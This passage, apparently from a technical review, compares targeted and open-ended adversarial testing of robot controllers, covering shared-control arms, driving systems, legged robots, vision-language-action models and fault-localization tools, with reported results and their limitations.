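The failures are better evidence than the coverage. Some were predictable, such as the arm going to the wrong bottle when the user steered erratically. But the arm also failed when the user steered almost perfectly, if one bottle stood close behind the other. It stopped when it reached the front bottle, although the user was still steering towards the back one.

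Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed these runs, read the code, and traced the failures to two details that worked together.

- The software assumed a constant cost while the arm was far from a bottle and a smaller, falling cost once it was near. As the arm passed the front bottle, that bottle suddenly looked much cheaper than the other, and the software became almost certain that the user wanted it.
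- The arm's movement was the sum of the user's command and the software's own. The simulated user pushed more gently when the arm was close to the next point on the path, so the software's command could cancel the user's.

When the researchers removed the falling cost, the arm reached the right bottle in both of the examples they had examined. But that cost also helps users line up the gripper, so the researchers suggest making the distance at which it begins scale with the gap between the bottles.

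The second detail depends partly on the simulated user. A user who pushed the joystick as hard as possible could free the arm, but only by pushing against it. But Fontaine and Nikolaidis based the gentle pushes on pilot studies, in which people pushed hard to correct the arm and then eased off. They also reproduced some of the failures on a physical arm and joystick.

A test aimed at one module might have found this failure but suggested the wrong repair. The inferred goal was wrong, so an automatic check would probably have identified goal inference as the cause. But the fault was in a cost function that goal inference and planning shared, and the arm stayed stuck because of how the software combined two commands. Fontaine and Nikolaidis argue that testing each component separately could not have shown how such a tightly coupled system would behave.

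The search found an even clearer interaction in linear policy blending, another way to share control. This method took a weighted average of the robot's command (60 per cent) and the user's (40 per cent). Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and the user steers left at 10 centimetres per second while the robot steers right at the same speed. The average is 2 centimetres per second to the right, so the arm moves almost straight into the obstacle, although either path alone would have been safe. Earlier theoretical work had predicted such collisions, and the search found them even with a nearly perfect user.

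### When each simulation takes minutes

The joystick task lasts a few seconds, so running 10,000 simulations is practical. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) wanted to test a longer task, in which a person labels three boxes while a robot arm stamps them. A single run can take a couple of minutes to simulate.

They trained a neural network, called a surrogate model, to predict the result of a run from the positions of the boxes. It first predicts where the arm and the person will spend their time, then uses this to estimate the completion time and the grid features. The search works in a loop:

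1. A quality-diversity algorithm fills a temporary grid using only the surrogate's predictions.
2. A separate program moves any box that is out of reach or overlaps another, changing the layout as little as possible.
3. The simulator runs a selection of these scenarios, and the real results go into the final grid.
4. The surrogate trains on the new results, and the loop starts again with an empty temporary grid.

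The search is still evolutionary. The surrogate is a trained network, but it only predicts results and does not act as an adversary. One version of the search also uses the network's gradients to choose its changes. The table gives QD-scores after 10,000 simulations, and these scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Joystick task | Boxes: distance apart, and belief in a wrong box | Boxes: length of the arm's path, and waiting time |
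|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 |
| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| Surrogate | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| Surrogate with gradients | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 |

The search with a surrogate did best in the first two columns, but its lead over MAP-Elites in the third was not statistically significant. The surrogate saved computing time only in the box task. In the joystick task, training it took longer than running more simulations.

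Only 2 to 4 per cent of the surrogate's predictions fell in exactly the right cell, but most were close enough for the simulated runs to spread across the grid.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that the arm worked efficiently when the bottles were far apart and the user steered the joystick almost perfectly. Bhatt and colleagues corrected this finding when their search with a surrogate model found failures in that part of the grid. MAP-Elites again found none there.

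Bhatt and colleagues recreated four scenarios from the box task with a real arm, while a person copied the simulated human's movements.

- The arm set off for the box that the person was also about to choose. By the time the software recognised this, the arm had to go all the way back to another box.
- The software inferred the person's goal correctly, but the straight path between two work areas brought the arm close to its joint limits. It had to stop and replan, which caused a long delay.
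- The software at one point gave a 90 per cent probability to the wrong box. This hardly mattered, because the arm was able to carry on to a box that the person didn't need yet.
- The person and the arm worked smoothly on separate boxes until only one was left, and one of them had to wait.

A test aimed at goal inference could have found the first of these scenarios. It would probably have missed the second and fourth, and it might have reported the third as a serious error. In one of the fastest scenarios, which took 31 seconds, the software at some point gave the wrong box an 80 per cent probability, but the boxes were so close together that the arm could switch between them quickly.

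These demonstrations show that the real system can fail if a person moves in a particular way, but not how often people move that way. Bhatt and colleagues explain that a study with people acting freely would need very many participants to see such rare failures, and protection against unexpected arm movements.

Some of the failures came from the simulation. In one case, an error in the file describing the robot made certain boxes unreachable in the simulator, though the real arm could reach them. Finding the error was useful, but a tester who counted those runs as controller failures would have been wrong.

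### Learned generators and larger robot models

Language models can also generate the tests. In *Teach-to-Crash*, a small model writes scenarios in which two cars move around the car under test. A more capable model reads the results and gives new instructions whenever progress stalls. Ghazal and colleagues tested the autopilot built into the CARLA simulator, at target speeds of 60 and 48 miles per hour.

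| Average over both speeds | Language models | PAFOT (genetic algorithm) | ChatScene (language model without feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that ended in a collision | 90.8% | 79.1% | 64.0% |
| Average difference between scenarios (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Distinct collisions per run | 404 | 246 | 244 |

The count of distinct collisions is generous because it treats two collisions as different if one car's speed falls in a different 10-mile-per-hour band at one of six points in the scenario. Almost every collision the language models caused was new by this measure. The average difference between scenarios is a more informative measure, by which the language models were well ahead of PAFOT but only slightly ahead of ChatScene.

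PAFOT caused more collisions per hour of simulated driving, 179 compared with 136 for the language models. But judging by the averages, the language models found more distinct collisions per hour, about 126 compared with 104 at the higher speed and about 144 compared with 132 at the lower speed. These rates leave out the computing needed to run the language models, which might cancel such a small lead.

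Scenarios written without advice ended in a collision slightly more often than those written with it, but the comparison is uneven because the advice came only when the search had stalled.

Zhao and colleagues applied quality-diversity search to vision-language-action models, single networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Their evolutionary method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers, including the positions of objects, the camera and the light. The features that define the search's grid of scenes come from the network's internal activity at the start of a run, so nobody has to choose them by hand. The arm tries each scene four times. If it fails every time, the scene scores zero, since the task may be impossible.

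On two of the three models, CMA-ES found about as many of these difficult but possible scenes as Q-DEG, but its scenes were more alike. On the third model, the most robust, Q-DEG found more. Zhao and colleagues explain that unusual scenes served as starting points for reaching others, as the 0.1 run did in the pavement example.

They then retrained each model on its own successes in the scenes each method had found and measured its average success rate on ordinary and difficult scenes.

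| Model | Before retraining | Retrained with CMA-ES scenes | Retrained with Q-DEG scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | 52.2% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| π₀.₅ | 67.2% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Retraining the weakest model on a narrow set of failures made it perform worse. The averages are slightly biased toward Q-DEG because one of the four sets of test scenes came from Q-DEG. All the retrained models also did worse on the ordinary tasks, some slightly and some considerably.

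Environment-designing agents, another kind of learned generator, create progressively harder tasks to train a reinforcement learning agent. Zhao and colleagues note that this work does not target modern vision-language-action models.

### Choosing between a targeted and an open-ended search

| | Targeted at one module | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester must supply | A chosen module, its outputs and a way to check them | A score for the whole robot and, for a grid, features to vary |
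| What it is best at finding | Errors in that module that make the robot fail | Interactions between modules, and conditions nobody thought to test |
| What it wastes effort on | Crashes with other causes | Many failures with the same cause |
| Where debugging starts | With one suspect | With a replay of the run |

An open-ended search still depends on the tester's assumptions, because someone usually chooses the grid's features. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had not included the alignment of the bottles as a feature. They noticed it only when they replayed failures from a part of the grid where they had expected none, and they suggest adding it to the next search. But each added feature multiplies the number of cells, so two features with 25 intervals each make 625 cells, and four make 390,625.

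The cost of a useful failure includes the engineer's time as well as the simulation:

cost per fault = (cost of simulation + failures inspected × cost of diagnosing each) / distinct faults found.

Diagnosing failures can easily take longer than finding them. A search of 10,000 joystick scenarios took about 20 minutes on 100 processor threads, but Fontaine and Nikolaidis then had to replay the failures and read the code. Kim and colleagues traced 520 failures of a car's planner to 15 causes by hand. At 15 minutes per failure, that would have taken 130 hours, or nearly nine hours per cause. A grid can reduce this work because failures in neighbouring cells often look alike, so an engineer can begin with one from each group. However, neighbouring failures can have different causes, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't explain why the robot fails.

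As the MoDitector results suggested, a targeted search suits a team that has just changed one module. For a new robot, or a familiar one in a new kind of building, the team doesn't know which module to suspect, so an open-ended search is the better way to start.

With enough time, a team could use both. For the delivery robot, it might work like this:

1. Run an open-ended search over pavement width, pedestrian speed and lighting.
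2. Take one failure from each group and rerun it several times without changes, then with correct perception, then with correct predictions.
3. If correct predictions prevent most of the failures in a group, aim a search at the predictor to learn when else it goes wrong.
4. Repair the predictor and run the open-ended search again, because the planner may behave differently with better predictions.

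If no single correction prevents a failure, the cause may be an interaction between modules, as with the last box, and there may be no single module to target. The failure could also have been unavoidable.

The two kinds of search can also share a grid. Bhatt and colleagues did this in the box task by using the software's highest belief in a wrong box as a feature. A high value in a slow run suggested that goal inference was the cause, while slow runs with a low value had to have another explanation. A grid for the delivery robot could use prediction error in the same way.

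## What can be tested separately when the controller is one neural network?

A single neural network that turns camera images into motor commands has no list of objects or forecast paths for a tester to check. It has only layers of numbers between its input and output, and nobody has specified what those numbers should be, so an oracle has nothing to compare them with. Counterfactual repair also fails, because there is no perception output to replace with the truth.

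A tester can still isolate factors outside the network. The network's inputs often arrive through distinct channels, such as an orientation reading and a speed command, so an adversary can disturb one at a time. The tester can also vary one physical condition, such as the lighting or an object's shape. Some testers divide the robot's behaviour into capabilities, such as perception and memory, but the network may not be divided that way.

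Suppose a robot arm fails to pick up a red cube from a red table but succeeds when the table is white. The comparison shows that the table's colour matters, but not whether the arm failed to detect the cube or located it and misjudged its edges.

### Toppling a four-legged robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries against neural networks that control the legs of the inspection robot ANYmal. The most capable of these networks had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves. An adversary could use three channels.

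| Channel | What the adversary changed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Speed forwards and sideways; turning rate | ±0.5 m/s; ±0.5 radians per second |
| Sensor readings | Error in the robot's estimate of its own roll, pitch and yaw | ±3 degrees |
| Pushes | Force on the feet | ±15 newtons |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its limit every 0.02 seconds, so a swing from one extreme to the other took at least 0.4 seconds. A 15-newton force is about 3 per cent of a 50-kilogram robot's weight. Shi and colleagues based the limits on experience in the field. When they compared the robot's orientation estimate with motion-capture recordings on a flat indoor floor, the error peaked at almost 3 degrees. They did not alter the joint sensor readings because modern joint sensors are very accurate.

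The adversary was a neural network that received the same observations as the controller and learned with PPO. With the weights that Shi and colleagues give for causing a fall, its reward at each step was

−1 + 0.1*g* + 0.05(*ω*ₓ² + *ω*ᵧ²) + 5 Σⱼ max(0, |*τ*ⱼ|/*τ*ₘₐₓ − 1).

The −1 applies while the robot stays up. *g* is −1 when the robot stands level and rises as it tips over, and *ω*ₓ and *ω*ᵧ are its roll and pitch rates. The last term adds up how far each motor's torque *τ*ⱼ exceeds its limit. The last three terms guide the adversary before it has caused any falls.

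An adversary trained with this reward alone tended to jump between extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do. Shi and colleagues therefore penalised large weights in its network. With smaller weights, a small change in the robot's state can cause only a small change in the disturbance, so the attack becomes smoother.

They also tried the simplest reward, the negative of the robot's own, which Lambert had suggested for this kind of test. The adversary trained with it did not make the robot fall. The robot scored zero once it had fallen but less than zero when it walked badly, so the adversary did better by making it walk badly. Removing the −1 also failed, perhaps because a fall then only ended a series of small rewards, as a collision did for the virtual factory worker.

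### No single channel was enough

The adversary toppled a robot running the prize-winning controller, both in simulation and on hardware, using only false commands and orientation errors. In the hardware tests, an early stop ended the run just before the robot hit the ground. When Shi and colleagues scaled the orientation errors down to 2 degrees or less, the robot stayed upright both in simulation and on hardware. They left pushes out of these tests because they could not reproduce them accurately on the real robot.

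They then trained a separate adversary in simulation for every combination of channels. Adversaries that used only commands, only orientation errors or only pushes did not topple the robot, but those that used any two channels or all three did. A tester who disturbed one channel at a time would have passed this controller. One channel might be enough if the limits allowed larger errors.

An attack can stay within limits on size and speed and still be unlikely. The real orientation error can reach almost 3 degrees, but it isn't timed to the robot's steps and the operator's commands. The adversary had no disturbance model, so its success doesn't show how often such a fall would happen. Shi and colleagues consider the risk in operation non-negligible, but they write that this controller rarely fails in the real world.

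The clearest evidence for using a learned adversary comes from tests of a simpler controller, which walked without any view of the ground. The adversary could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each axis, and it caused a fall every time. Four standard push tests, including constant and random pushes, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The comparison is uneven because the random pushes changed only once every two seconds, while the adversary could change its push at every control step.

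Shi and colleagues also compared the adversary with people, at more equal speeds. They gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot, using joysticks to push it and change its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, and the fastest took 4.0 seconds on average. An adversary limited to five changes per second, and without the joint readings that people could not see, took 1.38 seconds.

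Shi and colleagues also toppled a simulated robot that used model predictive control, the method in the factory robot, so this weakness is not limited to neural networks. The adversary sometimes used its surroundings. On stairs, it turned the robot towards an edge before attacking, which it did not do on flat ground.

### Retraining against the adversary

Shi and colleagues then continued the prize-winning controller's training in simulation, with the learned adversary replacing the usual random disturbances in 5 per cent of cases. They trained new adversaries against the retrained controller, which failed even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. On the real robot, the controller also withstood the attacks while an operator pushed it. Surviving a new adversary is better evidence than surviving the old one, although a new adversary can fail because its training went badly.

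The retraining had little effect on ordinary walking. On flat ground, rough ground, stairs and loose stones, the average error in the robot's speed changed by less than 0.01 metres per second. Average motor torque rose by at most 0.42 newton metres and fell by 1.76 on rough ground.

A second experiment started with a flaw that the researchers had put there themselves. They trained the simple controller with random pushes, but only from directions within 45 degrees of straight ahead or straight behind. The robot was then easy to topple from the side, and testing and retraining went like this:

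1. The first adversary learned to push the robot to the left until it fell.
2. After retraining against that adversary, the robot resisted pushes to the left much better but still fell when pushed to the right.
3. A second adversary learned to push it to the right.
4. After retraining against the second adversary, the robot resisted pushes in both directions better.

The retraining repaired only the side that the adversary had attacked, although an engineer who saw the first fall would probably have guessed that the robot was weak on the other side too. Shi and colleagues found that each adversary usually settled on one strategy, so one round of testing and retraining may leave similar faults in place.

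Wider random training would have prevented this flaw, but it wasn't enough in general. Another controller, trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second, still failed against a learned adversary limited to the same maximum force. It withstood stronger attacks than a controller trained without pushes, though, and retraining it against an adversary improved it further.

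### A map of conditions in which an arm fails

RoboMD, the adversary that changes a robot arm's surroundings, tests separate physical conditions rather than separate input channels. It needs only a record of which runs succeeded, so it can test a single network as easily as a modular controller.

Sagar and colleagues build its map from labelled runs. A neural network turns each run's camera image and a short text description into 512 numbers, which are the run's coordinates. For two runs at a distance *d* from each other, training tries to reduce

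- *d*, if both succeeded or both failed
- max(0, *m* − *d*), if one succeeded and the other failed.

If the margin *m* is 1, a success and a failure that are 0.3 apart add 0.7 to the total, and a pair more than 1 apart adds nothing.

The adversary gets less reward for a predicted failure the further that failure is from the recorded runs. This keeps its search where predictions are more reliable, but also steers it away from failures unlike any already recorded.

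Sagar and colleagues checked RoboMD's predictions on 500 pairs of conditions. In each pair, the arm had succeeded under one condition and failed under the other. RoboMD had to rate failure as more likely under the condition where the arm had failed, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Average accuracy over three tasks |
|---|---|
| RoboMD | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o, shown five examples | 54.3% |
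| Small image-recognition network | 50.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44.3% |

The general-purpose models in this comparison date from 2024, and current ones might do much better. A fairer test of what the reinforcement learning adds would rank conditions by their distance from known failures on the same map, without an adversary.

The real-world evidence is more limited. RoboMD correctly ranked four objects, including a piece of bread that was not in its training data, by how likely a physical arm was to fail with them. A random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of being correct.

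In another test, Sagar and colleagues dimmed a red light in steps while a simulated arm, trained in normal light, tried to lift a cube. The arm failed at the two brightest settings and succeeded at the other three. The runs moved steadily across the map as the light dimmed, and the largest jump came between the last failure and the first success. An engineer can use a series like this to estimate how much red light the controller can tolerate, but not to find out what goes wrong inside the network.

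The choice of failures to train on also seems to matter. When Sagar and colleagues retrained an arm on one to four of the known failures, its accuracy reached 71 to 80 per cent, compared with 93 per cent when they retrained it on the failures that RoboMD ranked highest.

### A bent plug and a misplaced knife

Two more recent methods also vary one physical condition at a time, but neither trains an adversary.

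In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the shape of the object a robot arm had to handle. Their search fixes some points on the object's surface, moves others and bends the rest smoothly to fit. It tries many variations in simulation, keeps the ones the arm handles worst, and alters them again. They then 3D-printed two altered USB plugs and had a real arm try to insert each one 40 times.

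| Controller | Original plug | Altered plug 1 | Altered plug 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 90% | 22.5% | 55% |
| Retrained on plug 1 | 85% | 90% | not tested |
| Retrained on plug 2 | 95% | not tested | 82.5% |

This controller received no image or scan of the plug, so it cannot have failed by misrecognising the shape. In one failure the plug twisted in the gripper when it touched the socket. The retrained controllers could insert the altered plugs, so the failures were avoidable. But without results for the two empty cells, it's unclear whether the controllers learned to handle unusual plugs or just one more plug each.

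The search contributed less than these figures suggest. In simulated grasping of 22 household objects, the search reduced the arm's success rate by 76 per cent on average, while random changes to randomly chosen points reduced it by 63 per cent. Many small changes of shape are apparently enough to make the arm fail more often.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, kept the task the same and added one dangerous object to the scene. They tested six vision-language-action models, each a single network. Their method first finds where the arm usually moves or grips and puts a suitable object there. It then shifts the object towards the arm's path about a centimetre at a time, up to ten times, stopping if the arm does something unsafe, such as picking up a knife.

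The reported rate of unsafe behaviour ranged from 64.9 per cent for the oldest model, OpenVLA, to 95.5 per cent for π₀.₅. These rates seem to depend on the repeated attempts. When Zhang and colleagues reran the finished scenes on the model each was made for, 46 to 71 per cent of single runs were unsafe. Placing the object without shifting it gave a rate of 39 to 57 per cent.

More capable models behaved unsafely more often. OpenVLA completed 76.5 per cent of the ordinary tasks. Its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1 per cent, but its unsafe rate was 26 percentage points higher. Some hazards arose only after the arm had completed an earlier step, and less capable models often failed to get that far, which may explain the difference. On real arms running π₀ and π₀.₅, knives and cups placed in the way led to unsafe behaviour in more than 80 per cent of runs, with ten runs per task.

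Zhang and colleagues also trained a second, smaller network to monitor π₀'s internal activity during a run and stop the arm before it did harm. On familiar tasks, this cut the rate of unsafe behaviour from 90.9 to 31.4 per cent, and the arm completed about 4 per cent fewer ordinary tasks. On new tasks, it cut the rate from 98.3 to 46.7 per cent, and the arm completed 10 per cent fewer. The internal activity therefore contains information about danger, but this doesn't mean that π₀ has a part that detects danger or that it uses the information to control the arm.

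### Are perception and memory parts of the agent?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, go further and assign each failure to a capability. They tested three agents that navigate simulated homes by following written instructions such as "walk from the kitchen to the living room". Their fuzzer, CanTest, rewrites the instructions with a language model and checks four capabilities at every step.

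| Capability | What CanTest compares | Failures found per agent | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The agent's labels and boxes for objects, with those from an image-labelling model | 61–75 | 84–86% |
| Memory | The agent's description of where it has been, with a record of what was there | 43–66 | 81–84% |
| Planning | The agent's route, with a near-shortest route from a full map | 49–66 | 86–90% |
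| Decision | The agent's next action, with its own plan | 60–65 | 95–97% |

When a run fails, CanTest takes each error in turn, replaces that one output with the correct one and reruns the rest of the run. If the agent now succeeds, the error counts as a cause. If several errors qualify, CanTest attributes the failure to the earliest. In one example, an agent stood in front of the mirror it was looking for, did not recognise it and walked away. In another, the agent reached the right bedroom, forgot that it had come from a different one, and left.

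This is a better rule than MoDitector's requirement that only one module made an error, because a harmless second error no longer disqualifies a run. But the repair rates in the table are weaker evidence than they look. CanTest attributes a failure to a capability only if correcting that capability made the run succeed, so all these failures should be repairable, yet between 3 and 19 per cent were not. Perhaps the agents or the language-model judge behave differently from run to run.

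The choice of correction can also affect which component is blamed for a failure. A correct route comes from a map of the whole building, which the agent never had. Giving the agent that route might help it succeed even if it got lost because it missed a doorway, much as an emergency stop prevents crashes that the planner did not cause. The rule about the earliest error reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If perception misses the same doorway at ten steps in a row, correcting one of those steps may not help, and planning may be blamed.

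An agent that sensibly abandons a bad plan has made a decision error by this definition, but CanTest would attribute a failure to that error only if following the plan would have led to success.

CanTest found 23 to 34 per cent more failures in total than the best of the three tools it was compared with. When Chen and colleagues removed the capability errors from its score, it found fewer failures. This suggests that measuring capabilities can help a search find more failures overall. But CanTest spreads its search across all four capabilities, so the result doesn't show that targeting just one would also find more failures overall.

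Whether the capabilities are real parts depends on the agent. The method works on these agents because each produces a list of objects, a memory, a route and an action that CanTest can read and replace. If replacing the memory changes what the agent does next, then memory is, for engineering purposes, a part of that agent. In this respect the agents resemble modular robots, even if neural networks do much of the processing inside them.

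An arm controlled by a single network has no separate memory or route that a tester can replace. If a tester sees it circle the same table twice and calls that a memory failure, the label describes the behaviour and may not identify the cause. Chen and colleagues used such labels when they sorted 100 failures by hand into eight types, including forgetting, looping and taking a detour. The labels are useful for checking that a search has found a variety of failures, but they are a poor guide to what to repair, because looping could come from bad perception, memory or planning.

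For a single network, the practical repair is usually to retrain the whole thing on the conditions that made it fail.

### Does retraining introduce new errors?

Retraining changes the same network that handles every other situation, so a repair in one place can cause a fault in another. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) showed in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* that this problem can be serious. Their wheeled robot followed a person using a neural network that turned laser readings into one of seven movements. They trained versions of the network that were guaranteed never to output a command to drive forward when the laser detected something within 20 centimetres. The guarantee covered every combination of readings in a set that was larger at each successive level.

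| Training | Accuracy on new data | Driving scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary network completed every scenario, but the researchers could construct laser readings that made it drive towards a large object 10 centimetres away. The safest network could not be made to do this, but it failed at its task. At levels 1 and 2, the failures happened only when the robot was driving forward, close to the situations the guarantee covered. A second network, which recognised hand gestures, showed the same pattern. It misread two gestures after ordinary training, two after training against changes of one brightness step per pixel, and 18 after training against changes of two steps.

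Lechner and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, such a network's expected error is at least as large outside the protected set as inside it. This proof compares two regions of one network, so it doesn't show that the protection increased the error outside the set. The driving scenarios are stronger evidence of that.

Newer techniques did not stop adversarial training from reducing accuracy. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained 456 models for three robot tasks, using larger networks, different architectures and improved training methods. These changes helped a little, but the loss of accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by about ten to one. In simulated driving, none of the adversarially trained networks could handle autumn or night-time scenes, which were missing from their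 training data.

Both studies trained networks to resist the worst possible change to each input, whether or not the robot would ever encounter it. Retraining on failures that an adversary has found is milder. Shi and colleagues used the adversary in only 5 per cent of cases and set realistic limits on its disturbances. They warn that a larger share can make a robot too cautious. The 2021 result is therefore a good reason to check what else has changed after retraining, but not a reason to avoid retraining on these failures.

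Those checks have given mixed results. Ordinary walking hardly changed in the tests by Shi and colleagues. Goel and colleagues say that retraining preserved performance on the original plug. That was true in most of their tests, but in simulation the controller retrained on plug 1 succeeded with the original plug 87.5 per cent of the time, down from 96 per cent.

Two 2025 studies of walking robots suggest that the amount of adversarial training matters. *Keep on Going* compares an adversary that attacks a humanoid robot at every step with one that attacks only when the robot is vulnerable. Constant attacks made the robot noticeably worse under small disturbances, because it had trained mostly in states it would rarely encounter. Selective attacks gave a better balance.

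*Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) reports that adversarial training helped a two-legged robot stay up 14 per cent longer under a constant push, for 9.7 seconds on average instead of about 8.5. The gain was larger when the robot's speed commands were noisy. At the highest noise level, the robot succeeded only 12 per cent of the time without adversarial training. But these tests measure resistance to disturbances, so a controller could do well in them even if it had become worse at something else.

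An engineer can look for such side effects by running the old and new controllers on the same ordinary tasks, then on failures left out of the retraining, and finally against a newly trained adversary. The left-out failures are especially informative when the controller is a single network. If a controller retrained on one bent plug can also insert a differently bent one, it has probably learned something general about plugs.

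## Why do robots fail, according to these tests?

Adversarial tests are better at showing when a robot fails than why. Part of the difficulty is that "why" can ask for three different things:

- the first error, meaning the module that was first to produce a wrong output
- a preventing change, meaning something that would have stopped the failure if it had been different
- the defect, meaning the mistake in the code, the training data or the requirements that an engineer should correct.

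### One collision, three answers

Suppose a delivery robot reverses across the path of a woman walking at 1.2 metres per second. The planner calculates a route that passes 30 centimetres in front of her. But every position it receives is a quarter of a second old, though marked as current. She walks 30 centimetres in that time, so the robot touches her.

The perception software makes the first error. Its list of objects places her 30 centimetres behind her true position. Prediction and planning then work correctly, but they use this wrong position.

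Either correct positions or a planned gap of 60 centimetres would have prevented the collision. The robot would also have missed her, by 10 centimetres, if she had walked at 0.8 metres per second.

The defect is a line of code that stamps each message with the time it was sent instead of the time of measurement. That line might be in a shared messaging library, outside all the modules. An engineer who blamed perception and retrained the object detector would not fix it. If the designers knew about the delay and accepted it, the defect is instead in the requirement, because the required gap of 30 centimetres was too small.

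Real robots have bugs like this. *ROBUST* (Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2024) describes software that reported a robot's joint positions without a timestamp, so other components ignored the messages as out of date.

Suppose the predictor also underestimates how far the woman will walk, by another 30 centimetres. If a tester corrects only perception or only prediction and reruns the encounter, the robot still hits her. Testing one correction at a time would suggest that neither module caused the collision, although either error alone is enough to cause it.

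Even the first error can be hard to identify. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) points out that each module may run hundreds or thousands of times in one scenario, and that its outputs change what the sensors pick up next.

### Rerunning a failure with something changed

The most direct way to find a preventing change is to rerun the failure with one thing different. Counterfactual repair, as in the tests of MoDitector, does this with a module's output. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, change the surroundings and the software's settings instead. Their method has four steps:

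1. Rebuild the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and everything around it.
2. Leave the software alone and find the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the accident. This identifies the trigger and provides an accident-free run.
3. Compare the messages between modules in the two runs to find the first module that behaved differently.
4. Restore the original surroundings and find the smallest change to that module's settings that prevents the accident.

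The third step saves a lot of simulation, because a system such as Apollo has more than 1,100 settings. Feng and colleagues tried the method on 144 accidents of 12 types and report that it found the responsible setting for each.

LAV, an open-source driving system that won a simulated driving competition in 2021, stopped for no apparent reason in the middle of a roundabout. One of its neural networks estimates from a camera image the probability that the car needs to brake, and LAV braked whenever the estimate exceeded 0.1. A red truck ahead looked enough like a red traffic light to raise the estimate to about 0.2. Either removing the truck or raising the threshold to 0.5 prevented the stop. Raising the car's maximum speed made no difference.

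Feng and colleagues call the threshold a misconfiguration. Changing it does prevent the failure, but the threshold may not be the defect. If a real red light in fog produced an estimate of 0.3, a car with the new threshold might run the light. Training the network on more red trucks could be a better repair, but ROCAS would not find it because its last step changes only settings.

Reproducing a failure and avoiding it are also different problems. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, define them for a simulated car that a neural network steers between obstacles:

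- A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that causes the same crash with all the others removed.
- A necessary explanation is a set of obstacles whose removal from the full scene prevents that crash.

In both cases, the set must contain no obstacle that it could do without.

In one test, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to cause a crash, and so were 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 did not prevent the crash. Removing both 1 and 3 did, although those two alone were not enough to cause it. Removing obstacle 6 would also have prevented the crash, but only because the car hit that obstacle.

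An obstacle's degree of responsibility is 1/*k*, where *k* is the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. Obstacle 6 therefore scores 1, and obstacles 1 and 3 score ½ each. Modules can be scored the same way. In the collision with two 30-centimetre errors, perception and prediction each score ½ because the tester has to correct both.

Checking every combination of obstacles is impractical, since 19 obstacles have 524,288 subsets. Yaacov and colleagues first rerun the crash 50 times with random obstacles removed and use the results to estimate each obstacle's responsibility. They then remove obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash no longer happens, and put back any whose removal was unnecessary. In every setting they tested, this took fewer runs than trying sets in order of size. The number of runs fell from 300 to 66 in one setting, but only from 340 to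 324 in another.

Under their definition, a crash counts as avoided even if the car then hits a different obstacle, so a tester who wants a safe run would have to check for that separately.

### Working back from a recording

Rerunning a failure requires a simulator that can reproduce it. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, present HINT, which uses language models to trace a failure from a recording to the code without rerunning it:

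1. Line up the outputs of all the modules in time, and find the interval in which the car broke its requirement.
2. Draw the scene from above and describe it in words.
3. List the module errors that could explain the failure, and check the most promising one against the recording. The check asks whether the module's output follows from its inputs, fits what later modules did and makes sense on the map.
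4. Decide whether that error was the source of the failure, a result of an earlier error, a reaction to one or a coincidence. Reject or refine the explanation, and repeat until it is specific enough.
5. Work out which code in the suspected module ran. Describe what it should do, using only the design documents, and what it does, using only the code.
6. Compare the two descriptions and rank the functions by how badly they disagree.

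Zheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a real bug in Apollo. The planner kept the car behind a nearly stationary vehicle that the car had room to overtake, because the prediction module had wrongly forecast that the vehicle would get in the way. That module has more than 29,000 lines of code, and the defect was one condition in a filter. The filter was supposed to make the car less cautious by discarding unlikely movements of nearby vehicles, but it also discarded likely ones.

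HINT was tested on nine real Apollo bugs and 63 deliberately inserted faults. The table shows how often each tool found the right class, a unit of code that groups related functions.

| | Real bugs | Inserted faults |
|---|---|---|
| HINT, right class ranked first | 4 of 9 | 27 of 63 |
| HINT, right class in the top five | 7 of 9 | 42 of 63 |
| General coding agent, right class in the top five | 5 of 9 | 18 of 63 |

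HINT identified the right module for eight of the nine real bugs, two more than the general coding agent. According to another table in the study, however, it ranked the right class first for only two of the nine. The results on inserted faults are stronger evidence of an advantage, though these faults may be easier to recognise than real ones.

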